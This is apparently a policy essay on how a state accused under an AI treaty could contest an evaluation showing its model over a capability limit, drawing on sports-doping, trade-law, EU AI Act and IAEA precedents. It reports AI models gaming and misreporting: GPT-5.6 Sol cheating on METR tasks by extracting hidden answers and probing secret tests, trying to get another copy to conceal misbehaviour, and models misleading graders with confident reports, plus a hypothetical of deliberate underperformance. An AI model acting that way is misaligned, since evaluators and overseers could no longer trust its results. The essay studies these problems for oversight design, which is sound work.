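Veerpalu won in March 2013, more than two years after he gave the sample. The Court of Arbitration for Sport said in a press release, *CAS declares the testing method for the detection of human growth hormone* (2013), that many factors suggested he had in fact used the hormone. Owen reports in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* that laboratories stopped routine testing for more than a year while WADA had the limits recalculated from more data. The new limits for men were 1.84 and 1.91, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA asks for retrospective human growth hormone testing*. Veerpalu's results would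 have exceeded these limits too. WADA lost the case because it could not show how it had reached its original limits, even though they were nearly right.

State A can't copy Veerpalu's argument exactly. *Arbitration CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), a Court of Arbitration for Sport decision about a Finnish skier, explains that decision limits are evidence of doping and not rules in themselves. The 20% limit, by contrast, is a rule that State A agreed to when it signed the treaty. If the treaty had banned "dangerous" models and left the number to the inspectorate, State A could attack the number directly.

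State A can still ask whether a score of 20% indicates the same capability as it did when the negotiators chose that threshold with particular tasks and tools in mind. If the inspectorate has since replaced 30 leaked tasks with easier ones, a weaker model could now score 20%. State A should be able to see how the inspectorate compared the old tasks with the new.

### The case for secrecy

The inspectorate keeps its tasks secret so that developers cannot train models on them. SWE-bench Verified shows how easily models can end up trained on test tasks even when nobody intends to cheat. If a company subject to a treaty limit trained a model on the tasks deliberately to get a low score, the inspectorate would clear a model that was over the limit.

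Fischer and Berry report that WADA also worried that athletes might game its test, but argue that scientific openness matters more. Their argument is convincing for the calculation of a limit, which is of little use to an athlete, but less so for the tasks in an AI test, which lose much of their value once a developer has them.

Some tests need less secrecy. Epoch AI also tests models on a public list of mathematical problems that were unsolved when it drew up the list, so there were no answers to leak. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. As of 29 October 2026, every model Epoch had tested was trained on data that ended before the first solution. But a developer could teach a model to fail on the listed problems, and an inspectorate could hardly publish a list of real computer systems that nobody has yet broken into.

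### Five ways to open a test

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows almost complete secrecy about the tests. Under its *Article XIII*, the inspectorate chooses the tests and can change them. Governments "may be informed which tests are conducted", and the inspectorate may give them a summary of the results. Its head may release more if that could be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Governments have no right to any of this information. This makes some sense in the draft, where test results help to decide whether the limits need revision. In State A's treaty, the same words would allow the inspectorate to accuse a government of a breach and tell it only the name of the test.

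There are at least five more generous arrangements:

| Arrangement | What State A gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open the design before testing | It can object before there is an accusation | Companies can train on the tasks |
| Open the design after a finding | It can check everything that counted against it | The inspectorate has to replace the tasks |
| Seal the design and open it later | It can prove that nobody changed the design | A bad task can stay hidden until the opening |
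| Let cleared experts inspect it | It gets a full check without copies leaving the office | It has to trust experts who cannot tell it everything |
| Open only part of the set | It gets an idea of the quality of the tasks | Faults in the other tasks stay hidden |

A treaty can combine them, and it can treat the tasks differently from the rest of the design.

#### Before testing

The instructions, attempts, scoring rule and reasons for the limit can be public from the start. A government that has had a year to object to them will find it harder to call them unfair after it loses.

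Chemical weapons inspectors already let states check their equipment before using it. Under the annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states approve a list of equipment, and the OPCW calibrates it and protects it from tampering. When the inspectors enter the country, the inspected state can examine their equipment and turn away anything that does not match the approved description or lacks the right documents. It cannot use the check to extend the inspection deadlines.

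An AI treaty could treat the evaluation agent and the grader as equipment. Governments would approve a particular version, and State A could check that the inspectorate had used it. But this would not help much against a faulty grader. The chemical convention lets a state check that a device is the approved one, but not reopen the question of whether the approved device works. Under a similar rule, governments would have to find any faults before approving the grader, and some have nobody who could do that.

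#### After a finding

Opening the tasks after a finding limits the damage, because State A needs them only if it is accused. But if each contest used up 27 tasks, a set of 100 would have 19 left after three contests. New tasks take a lot of work to produce. Someone has to write and check each one, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours just to solve. A state might also invite a finding on an unimportant model to get the tasks before it tested an important one.

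#### Sealed commitments

A sealed commitment is a way to prove later that a file has not changed, without showing it to anyone now. For State A's case it would work like this:

1. Before the test, the inspectorate saves each of the 100 tasks, with its grader, in a separate file. Another file holds the instructions, the scoring rule and the rule for broken tasks.
2. It adds a long random number to each file. Without it, someone could guess the contents of a short file and check whether the guess was right.
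3. It runs each file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to work back to the file or make another file that matches.
4. It sends the 101 fingerprints to all the governments in the treaty, which keep them with the date. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the tasks.
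5. It runs the test. The software records the fingerprint of each task in the transcript.
6. If State A contests the finding, the inspectorate shows the files and random numbers to State A or its experts.
7. They run the same formula. If the fingerprints match, these are the files that existed before the test.

Because every task has its own fingerprint, the inspectorate can open 27 and leave 73 sealed. It must also announce in advance which set it will use, because otherwise it could seal several versions and later open the one that gave the result it wanted.

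The method would have let the judges in Veerpalu's case answer one of their questions, whether WADA had changed its mind after seeing the data. Fischer and Berry complain that WADA never produced a plan written before the analysis. If WADA had sealed a plan that named the curve and the reasons for excluding samples, the judges could have checked. But a sealed plan may still not be sensible, and following the seven steps carefully does not fix a bad task.

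#### Opening part of the set

A sample can show whether the tasks are generally sound, but its chance of including a bad task depends on where it is drawn from. Suppose again that ten of the 100 tasks accept wrong answers and all ten are among the 27 passes. If the inspectorate opens ten tasks at random from the whole set, State A has a 67% chance of seeing at least one bad task. If it opens five at random from the 27 passes, the chance is 92%, and half as many tasks are lost.

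One bad task is not enough to overturn the finding, since 26 of 99 is still over 26%, but it would be a good reason to look at the rest. The draw should take place in front of State A after the inspectorate has sealed the set, so that neither side can choose convenient tasks.

#### Cleared experts

A cleared expert examines secret material for the accused state and promises not to pass it on. Under the specimen notice, State A's experts can already read the transcripts at the inspectorate's office, but they cannot examine the grader's code or the test environment. They need access to both, and a computer with no outside connection on which to test whether the grader accepts wrong answers.

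This would take a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-bench Pro. If State A did the same and each review took two hours, a team of five would need 270 hours in total, or about seven working days, to review the 27 passes. Reviewing all 100 tasks would take the team 1,000 hours, or 25 working days, which is more working days than the notice's 30-day period contains. State A could check the passes while the inspectorate checked the failures, and each could look at the other's work.

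The experts could report faults by task number. A report that "task 41 accepts an empty file" would give State A what it needs for its defence while revealing very little to its company. But the experts would still remember the other tasks, and people who know enough to judge the tasks often work for AI developers, or soon will. The treaty could bar experts from working for developers for a year or two, but then fewer good ones would volunteer.

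State A should choose its own experts, because it will not believe a reassuring report from people the inspectorate picked. The inspectorate should be able to object to an expert who works for the accused company. A state with no suitable specialists could choose from a list of foreign ones, paid from the inspectorate's budget. That state would then have to trust an expert it does not know to judge whether the other 99 tasks were fair.

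## Handing over the raw outputs and the scoring

State A's experts need the record of Model M's runs to find out what it actually did, because the test design shows only what it was supposed to do. The notice's total of 27 gives them very little basis for a challenge. Model M could have passed all 27 tasks legitimately, or passed 19 legitimately and eight by a trick, or the spreadsheet could have counted a task twice. The notice would look the same in each case.

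### What belongs in the record

| Part of the record | What it contains | What State A might find |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Every prompt, output, tool call and result, plus the model's written reasoning if testers can see it | Model M copied an answer instead of working it out |
| Environment logs | Files opened, programs run and connections made | Model M did something that the transcript leaves out |
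| Settings | The build, safeguards, instructions, tools and time limits | The agents allowed twice the permitted time |
| Grader decisions | The verdict on each run, with reasons | The grader believed Model M's claim that it had finished |
| Discarded runs | Runs that crashed or that somebody stopped, and why | Model M got a second try at tasks it had failed |
| Human overrides | Who changed a verdict, and why | An inspector turned a failure into a pass without giving a reason |
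| Calculation | The steps from 100 verdicts to 27% and its range | The total includes a task twice |

Discarded runs are easy to forget because they don't appear in the total. When a run crashes for reasons unrelated to the model, the evaluation agent has to decide whether to restart it. Suppose it also restarts runs that Model M failed. If Model M has a one-in-five chance of passing each task, it should pass about 20 of the 100. Another 35 tries at failed tasks would add seven passes on average, bringing the total to about 27. All 100 final transcripts would be genuine, and only the discarded ones would show the extra tries.

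Overrides should be handled with the same care, including those an inspector proposed and a superior rejected. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* to the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors attach differing observations to their final report. An inspector who thought three of the 27 passes were doubtful should likewise be able to attach a note saying so, and State A should see it.

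### Protecting the logs

The record is weak evidence if the evaluation agent, the tested model or an inspector can edit it. OpenAI told METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, about incidents with its GPT-5.6 Sol model that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour (METR, 2026). A separate program should therefore keep the log, on a computer that neither the agent nor Model M can reach.

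The software can prevent gaps in the record by numbering each run before it starts and sending that number to a computer outside the inspectorate's control, perhaps one that belongs to another international body. If that computer lists 135 runs and the record contains 100, the inspectorate has to account for the other 35.

The software can make changes to the log detectable by using the same kind of fingerprint as a sealed commitment. It calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on everything earlier in the log. If somebody deletes entry 400, the later fingerprints no longer match. A careful forger could recalculate them all, so the software should also send the latest fingerprint to the outside computer every few minutes. The forger could then secretly rewrite only the entries added since the software last sent a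 fingerprint.

This shows that nobody changed the log later, but not that it was complete or accurate when the software wrote it. State A's company can help check that with its own logs of what its service received and sent. After the notice, the inspectorate can tell the company which accounts the agents used. If the two sets of logs agree, neither side needs to argue about what Model M wrote. If they differ, somebody has to find out why, because the company could have altered its logs too.

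### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can be right most of the time and still produce a false accusation. Suppose Model M completed 20 of 100 tasks, the most the treaty allows, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of real failures. On average, it would pass 19 of the 20 completed tasks and eight of the 80 failed ones. It would judge 91 of the 100 runs correctly but count 27 successes, seven over the limit.

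Wrong passes do more damage than wrong failures here because Model M fails most of the tasks. Each percentage point on the wrong-pass rate adds 0.8 of a task to the total, while each point on the wrong-fail rate removes only 0.2. The inspectorate should therefore publish both rates instead of a single accuracy figure. With both, anyone can estimate the true score:

true score = (reported score − wrong-pass rate) ÷ (1 − wrong-pass rate − wrong-fail rate)

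In this case that is (27% − 10%) ÷ (1 − 10% − 5%), or 20%.

To measure the rates, people have to judge runs without seeing the grader's verdict, since a reader who knows that the grader passed a run may look for reasons to agree. They also need many runs. If the grader passed none of 30 failed runs, its wrong-pass rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failed runs with no wrong passes. The runs also have to come from tasks and models like those in the dispute, because a grader that is accurate on short answers may be less accurate on a transcript of a day's work.

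A model that grades transcripts can also be misled by text written by the model it is judging. If Model M ends a run with a confident report that everything works, the grader may accept the report without checking the files.

The inspector who read the 27 passes may have caught such mistakes or may have trusted the grader. State A can find out which only if it gets the grader's reasons and the inspector's notes. The formula can't replace either, because it can show that a total is probably too high but not which passes are wrong.

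### When the model takes a shortcut

Even if the grader applies its instructions perfectly, a model may pass by cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

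METR normally marks runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave about 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

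State A could face the same problem. Suppose all 100 tasks are sound and the grader followed its instructions, but State A's experts find a forbidden shortcut in eight of the 27 passes. In one of them, Model M had to repair a program. It opened a folder that was off limits under the task's instructions, read the expected results and wrote a program that only printed them.

| Treatment of the shortcuts | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Model M's score |
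|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | 27% |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 20.7% (19 of 92) |
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 19% |

Model M breaks the 20% limit under two of these rules and not under the third. State A will argue that the eight passes should count as failures, because Model M has not shown that it can do the work. The inspectorate could reply that real attackers take shortcuts too, and that a model's ability to get around restrictions is itself worrying. But a real company is unlikely to leave the answer in a folder, so the eight passes are weak evidence of what Model M could do outside the test.

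Marking these runs as failures may understate what Model M can do, because it may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly. A company could even exploit the rule by training its model to cheat in obvious ways whenever it recognises a test, so that its successes no longer count. Discarding the runs offers little protection against this, since enough cheating would leave nothing to score. It also makes the result less certain, as the 95% range for 19 of 92 is about 14% to 30%.

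As with broken tasks, the scoring rule should settle this before the test. The inspectorate should report all three figures whichever rule it uses. It could also close the loopholes and repeat the eight tasks. State A would then be over the limit if Model M passed two of them without exploiting a loophole.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. METR believes the agent software's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions never mentioned the folder, it is harder to argue that opening it was forbidden. The record should therefore give a reason for each run labeled as cheating, as it does for each pass.

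METR also had further test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI, which it used to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best models. Relying on this evidence is reasonable in a risk assessment, but a trend among other companies' models cannot prove that State A broke a treaty.

### What trade law requires

Trade law has a well-developed rule for accusations that rest on a calculation. A company dumps goods, roughly, when it sells them abroad for less than it charges at home. The importing country can investigate and add a duty based on the dumping margin, which is the gap between the two prices. Like Model M's 27%, the margin depends on many choices about what to count.

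Article 6.9 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires investigators to disclose the "essential facts" behind their decision early enough for the accused to respond before it is made. Both the exporters and their government have this right. *China* (2012), a WTO Appellate Body ruling on Chinese duties on American electrical steel, held that investigators need not disclose everything they have, but must disclose the facts that matter for imposing the duty and those that matter for not imposing it. For State A, these would include failed runs, discarded runs and any doubts an inspector had about the 27 passes.

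Three years later, the same body ruled on Chinese duties on steel tubes from Japan and the European Union. China's commerce ministry had described the data behind its calculations for two European producers without disclosing the data themselves. A lower panel thought a description could be enough, since the data had come from the producers. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a company that has handed over its sales records cannot know which ones the investigators used. The ministry should have made clear which sales it had counted and how it had adjusted the figures and calculated the margin.

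This would be a useful precedent if the inspectorate told State A to look in its company's own logs. The logs might show what Model M wrote, but not which runs the inspectorate counted or why. The lower panel had also found that data would be of little use without the method, a point that nobody appealed, and the same applies to 100 transcripts without the scoring rule.

Confidential data makes disclosure harder. In a dispute over Russian duties on vans from Germany and Italy, USTR, the US government's trade office, argued that investigators must designate information as confidential and provide public summaries of it. The panel ruled against Russia on disclosure because of how its investigators had handled confidentiality. On appeal, Russia argued that the panel should have examined how the investigators disclosed the facts. Brink, in *New directions by the Panel in Russia—Commercial Vehicles*,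 thinks the panel strengthened the duty to disclose essential facts.

Russia's objection raises a fair point for an AI treaty. An inspectorate might have a good reason to withhold a piece of attack code and still tell State A too little to answer the charge. It might also provide an adequate summary without having a good reason to withhold the code. Whoever reviews the case should check both the reason for secrecy and what State A received.

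The United States has a quick procedure for correcting simple errors in anti-dumping calculations. Under the regulation 19 CFR 351.224, the Commerce Department normally releases its calculations within five days of announcing a decision. The parties then have five days to point out "ministerial errors", meaning mistakes in arithmetic, copying and the like, and the department corrects those it accepts.

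An inspectorate could copy this almost unchanged. It would send State A a spreadsheet with one row per run, showing the task number, the verdict and whether a person had changed the verdict. This would reveal nothing about the tasks. If task 41 appears twice, State A can say so in a short letter before it submits its full answer. The dispute over whether the eight shortcuts should count is about the rule, so it would remain part of the main case.

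### Europe's rules for testing companies' models

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing law on contesting a model evaluation. It protects model providers, not states, but a treaty could borrow from it.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models to check a company's compliance or investigate serious risks. When the Commission requests access to a model, it has to give its purpose and reasons. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

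The next article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Article 94*, also gives companies the procedural rights in an older law on product checks. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a decision. They must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before deciding. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

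The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its answer before fining it. Detailed rules for this took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

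After receiving the preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, electronically or at the Commission's premises. These advisers cannot be employees of the company or pass on what they learn. If they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends, they must report it.

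The Commission can also require anyone who claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what they removed. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. An AI treaty should apply the same rules to the inspectorate, which might otherwise mark every transcript secret to save time.

But these rules leave two gaps that would matter to State A. They exclude the Commission's internal documents from the file, although it can still disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. Transcripts of the 27 passes would probably be disclosed for that reason. It is less clear whether a discarded run, or an email in which a tester doubted the grader, would be disclosed, because those would help the accused and not the accuser. The trade rule is better here because it also covers facts that count against the finding. A treaty should specify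 that no part of the test record counts as an internal document.

The other gap is that, during an evaluation, the Commission can order a company to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the company from collecting the test questions, but it also removes the second record that could confirm or contradict the Commission's. An inspectorate with this power would have to send fingerprints of its logs to an outside computer, because otherwise the accused state would have only the inspectorate's word for what happened.

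### Copies, redactions and reading rooms

The notice of 2 June forbids copies of the transcripts, but chemical weapons inspectors have to share more with the state they inspect. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, that state can watch all their verification activities and, on request, get copies of the data they gather about its facilities. When the inspectors want a photograph, representatives of the state or the facility take it, and each side keeps a copy. Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors give the state their preliminary findings in writing, with a list of the samples, data and other material they are taking away.

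State A has a stronger case for copies than a state that watched the inspection, because none of its officials were present when the agents tested Model M. The inspectorate objects that a transcript contains the task, which it may want to use again.

In this case, though, a ban on copies may protect very little. The agents used the company's public service, so every task passed through its servers. If the treaty requires the company to keep its logs, and the notice gives the dates of the test, its engineers have a good chance of finding the tasks themselves. The inspectorate cannot ask the company to switch off logging before a surprise test without revealing that a test is coming. It could keep its most valuable tasks for tests on a copy of the model running on its own computers. The inspectorate should probably treat any tasks it sends through a company's service as used up, which gives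 it less reason to refuse copies.

Some transcripts are also dangerous because of what they contain. If a task asks for a working attack on common software, the transcript of a successful run includes one. Other transcripts may reveal a company's secrets, such as its hidden instructions to the model. State A may already know these if the company is domestic, but a small state that hosts a foreign company's model may not, and the company will not want that state's government to have them.

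Full release would give State A the best chance to find mistakes. Its engineers could search all 100 transcripts at once, compare them with their own logs and use their own software. But each copy can leak, and State A cannot withdraw an attack once it is on the internet.

Redaction takes less work and is fine for a password or a customer's name, but it works badly when the dangerous part is also the evidence. If an accused state had received GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts with all the attack code blacked out, nobody there could have seen that the model was attacking the test itself. Redaction might likewise hide all eight shortcuts in State A's case.

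A supervised reading room lets cleared experts see everything, but they have to travel, work without their usual software and explain the case to colleagues who have seen none of it. The inspectorate can also make the work needlessly harder, for example by providing one slow computer that cannot search the files.

State A should get copies of the settings, verdicts, grader's reasons, overrides and calculation on the first day, because they are mostly harmless. A few words may have to be removed where they describe a task too closely. State A should also get copies of any transcripts that contain nothing hazardous and involve only tasks the inspectorate no longer needs. The other transcripts should be kept in the reading room, on computers that can search them and run the programs that Model M wrote. Experts should be able to take their notes away once somebody has checked them for attack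 code. The check should take no more than a day, and the team that ran the test should not see the notes.

The developer should not decide what State A can see. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under a similar agreement, a company could block evidence that its own government needed or that an accuser wanted to use.

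### Who else gets the record

State A may also know less about its own case than other governments do. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including inspection results and monitoring data, without filtering or withholding any of it. Other members have no such right. In a dispute, they get "appropriate information" from the Executive Council, which the same two countries lead.

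If the United States accused a smaller country under this draft, the United States could study the whole record while the accused country waited for the Council to decide what was appropriate to share. The accused country's companies might also have their secrets passed to the two governments whose companies they compete with. The draft requires inspectors on a challenge inspection to pass only pertinent information to the Council, but that is hard to reconcile with a duty to give two Council members everything.

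Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China will insist on checking compliance for themselves. They are probably right, since neither is likely to rely on an international body's summary when it thinks its survival is at stake. The imbalance would be easier to accept if the accused state automatically received whatever any other government had received about its model, on the same day and in the same form. The United States and China would keep their own access under this rule. They might still object to sending attack code to a government they distrusted, but they could agree to let that government's experts examine those files in the reading room.

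## Relying on evidence the state is not shown

The inspectorate can use a reading room to show State A evidence that it is free to share. Some evidence belongs to someone else, who may forbid the inspectorate to show it to State A even there.

Suppose the inspectorate tested Model M because another government, State B, had warned that the model was unusually good at long tasks. State B learned this from an engineer at the company who secretly passes on internal emails. If State A reads the warning, it may work out who the engineer is. If the information had instead come from an intercepted call, State A would learn which of its calls State B can hear.

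Commercial secrets cause a similar problem. The inspectorate may rent its evaluation agent from a company that will not reveal the agent's instructions, especially to a state whose own companies compete with it. The inspectorate can avoid this by requiring, before it signs the contract, that the company let an accused state's experts examine the agent, but it has no similar leverage over a government that withholds evidence to protect a spy.

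State B's warning does little harm if it only prompted the test, because State A can still contest the 27 passes. It does more harm if the inspectorate also reports, on State B's word, that the company runs a stronger version of Model M for the army. State A cannot easily disprove that claim without knowing where the stronger version is supposed to be.

### Special inspections under nuclear safeguards

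The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In a routine inspection, its staff visit agreed points at sites the state has declared. In a special inspection, they make extra visits, or go to places and see information outside the routine arrangements. These rules come from the IAEA's template for agreements with individual states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

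Paragraph 73 gives two grounds for a special inspection. The Agency may want to verify a report in which the state disclosed something unusual, such as a possible loss of material. Or it may consider the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the Agency to do its job. The second ground is broad, and the Agency can use it without proving any wrongdoing.

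Under paragraph 77, the Agency and the state must consult at once, and the Agency gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they cannot agree, the state can ask the Board of Governors, a body of member governments, to consider the question, and can take part in the discussion. Either side can also take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding.

If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to provide access without delay, even if arbitration has begun. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report this to the UN. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, but the arbitrators cannot review the finding.

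The Agency has to tell the state the results of its inspections and the conclusions it has drawn. None of these paragraphs gives the state a right to see what another government has told the Agency, or forbids the Agency to use it.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. David Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997) reports that North Korea declared its nuclear material the next month and showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium. North Korea said it had extracted all of this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Extraction also leaves radioactive waste, whose composition should match that of the plutonium if both came from the same fuel.

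The plutonium samples from North Korea did not match the waste samples. Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inferred from the waste that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and from the plutonium that it had waste it had not shown them. The plutonium also seemed to have come from several operations, not one. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared the samples to two gloves that don't match, in a briefing to the UN Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. The analysts could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

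More waste might provide the answer. Waste is also much harder to hide than plutonium, because producing each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The Agency had reason to suspect two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre, and in September 1992 North Korea let officials visit both. At one they found nothing nuclear, and the Agency did not pursue it further. At the other they saw a building that appeared to have one storey, with military equipment inside. The Agency later saw satellite pictures taken during the building's construction, which showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures, from that autumn, showed what looked like a waste store being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Fischer writes that the United States supplied the images.

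The Agency asked to return to the building, visit the covered site and take samples at both. North Korea replied that the sites were military. In January 1993 it also objected that the Agency had used information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

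On 9 February, Blix formally requested a special inspection and attached a list of the main inconsistencies. It was the Agency's first attempt to use the procedure at a place a state had not declared. The Board met in closed session later that month, heard about the samples and saw the satellite pictures. In an oral account from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a speaker recalls that the Board had never had such a presentation. On 25 February, the Board declared access essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

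On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans the spread of nuclear weapons. It called the American intelligence fabricated and argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise espionage by an enemy. It also predicted that the United States would demand access to one military site after another. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

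North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that in September North Korea still wanted the Agency to apologise for acting on "false information from the third country". A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the nuclear programme and put off the disputed inspection for at least five years. At the end of 1995, according to Fischer, the Agency still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was complete.

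North Korea could check part of the evidence against it. The plutonium and the waste were its own, so it could measure them again. It also had the list of inconsistencies, which its experts argued over with the Agency's for many hours. It could not check the satellite pictures in the same way, because someone looking at a picture on a screen cannot tell when it was taken or whether it has been altered. But North Korea knew what was under its own building, and it could have answered a false picture by letting the inspectors in. State A would have no similar way to answer a secret set of tasks.

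The Board's finding was also mainly about the refusal of access, which is a narrower charge than building a bomb. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that in November 1993 Blix was still stressing that the Agency had not asserted that North Korea was diverting material to weapons. However, the pictures had helped to select the sites, and refusing to open them became a breach. A rule that secret evidence can only start an inquiry therefore protects a state less than it seems to, because the state can break the treaty by resisting the inquiry. The request to North Korea was reasonable because the Agency already had grounds for suspicion, which North Korea could examine.

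### Iran's "alleged studies"

Secret documents were a much larger part of the case against Iran. Other governments had given the Agency papers about what it called the "alleged studies", which covered converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning a missile to carry a nuclear warhead. In May 2008 the IAEA (2008) told Iran that it had to resolve the questions about these studies, among others, before the Agency could give assurances that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activity.

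Iran said the documents were forged or fabricated and that it had never had a weapons programme. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* explains that much of the material had reached the Agency only in electronic form and that the Agency had no permission to give Iran copies. Iran blamed the United States for this in a statement in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*. It said its officials had seen the documents only as a PowerPoint presentation. Its experts took notes, reviewed the electronic versions in three days and replied in writing.

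Iran could raise some objections from slides alone, such as whether a workshop named in the documents existed and what it made. But an expert looking for signs of forgery needs the file itself, with its editing history, or preferably the paper original. In 2003, the Agency received letters that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. It compared their format and signatures with those of real letters from Niger's government, and told the Security Council that they were not authentic. This shows why Iran's request for copies was fair, though it doesn't mean the Iranian documents were forged.

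The Agency looked for support elsewhere. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (November 2011) set out the basis for its concerns in more detail in an annex. By then the Agency had information from more than ten governments, its own interviews and satellite pictures, and Iran. It judged the information credible overall, partly because the sources agreed about the people, the dates and the technical details. Such agreement is strong evidence if the sources are independent. But if several governments had obtained the same file, they would agree whether or not it was genuine, and Iran had no way to find out whether this had happened.

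In 2015, while Iran was concluding a nuclear deal with six other countries, it agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle the remaining questions about its nuclear programme. Iran supplied written explanations and documents, and the IAEA asked about anything ambiguous. Technical experts from the two sides met, and the IAEA checked several places, including the military site at Parchin, according to its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

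Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, gave the Board the conclusions in December, in a statement that the IAEA published. He said that before the end of 2003 Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, and that some activities had continued afterwards. None of this work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The Agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

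Neither Iran nor its critics accepted all of this. RFE/RL (2015) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that the report showed no sign of a military programme and that even the part about studies was incorrect. The Wisconsin Project complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that on most of the 12 disputed issues the Agency had only repeated its evidence from 2011, because Iran had disclosed so little. The Agency's assessment was careful, but after more than seven years of questions the argument over the documents was still unsettled.

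### Using a secret test without letting it prove the breach

Suppose the inspectorate refuses to show State A any of the 100 tasks, even after the finding. The most protective rule would let the inspectorate use the secret test to decide which models to investigate, but not to prove a breach. After the 27 passes, it would run a second test with tasks it was willing to show State A, and only the second score would count as evidence of a breach.

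The inspectorate could keep a reserve of such tasks and use them only when a model passed too many tasks in the secret set, so most companies would never see them. The inspectorate could also run this second test on the public service before notifying State A, so that the company had no warning. State A could then examine every task that counted against it.

The rule creates a safety risk. If the second set were harder or covered different skills, a model that was over the limit might pass only 18 tasks and go undetected. Somebody has to check in advance, on other models, that the two sets give similar scores. If Model M runs only on the company's own servers, with no public service, the inspectorate also needs access for the second test. State A would then be in North Korea's position, because refusing access could itself be a breach. Before demanding access based on a secret score, the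 inspectorate should have to show somebody outside the testing team that the score is clearly over the limit, not just a pass or two above it.

### Requiring corroboration

A more lenient rule would let the secret score count as proof if it is supported by evidence that State A can test. It is hard to decide how much support is enough. An advertisement that calls Model M "great at long projects" fits the finding but is far from showing that the model can complete more than 20 of the tasks. The company's records of its tests on similar tasks would be much stronger evidence, and State A could check them.

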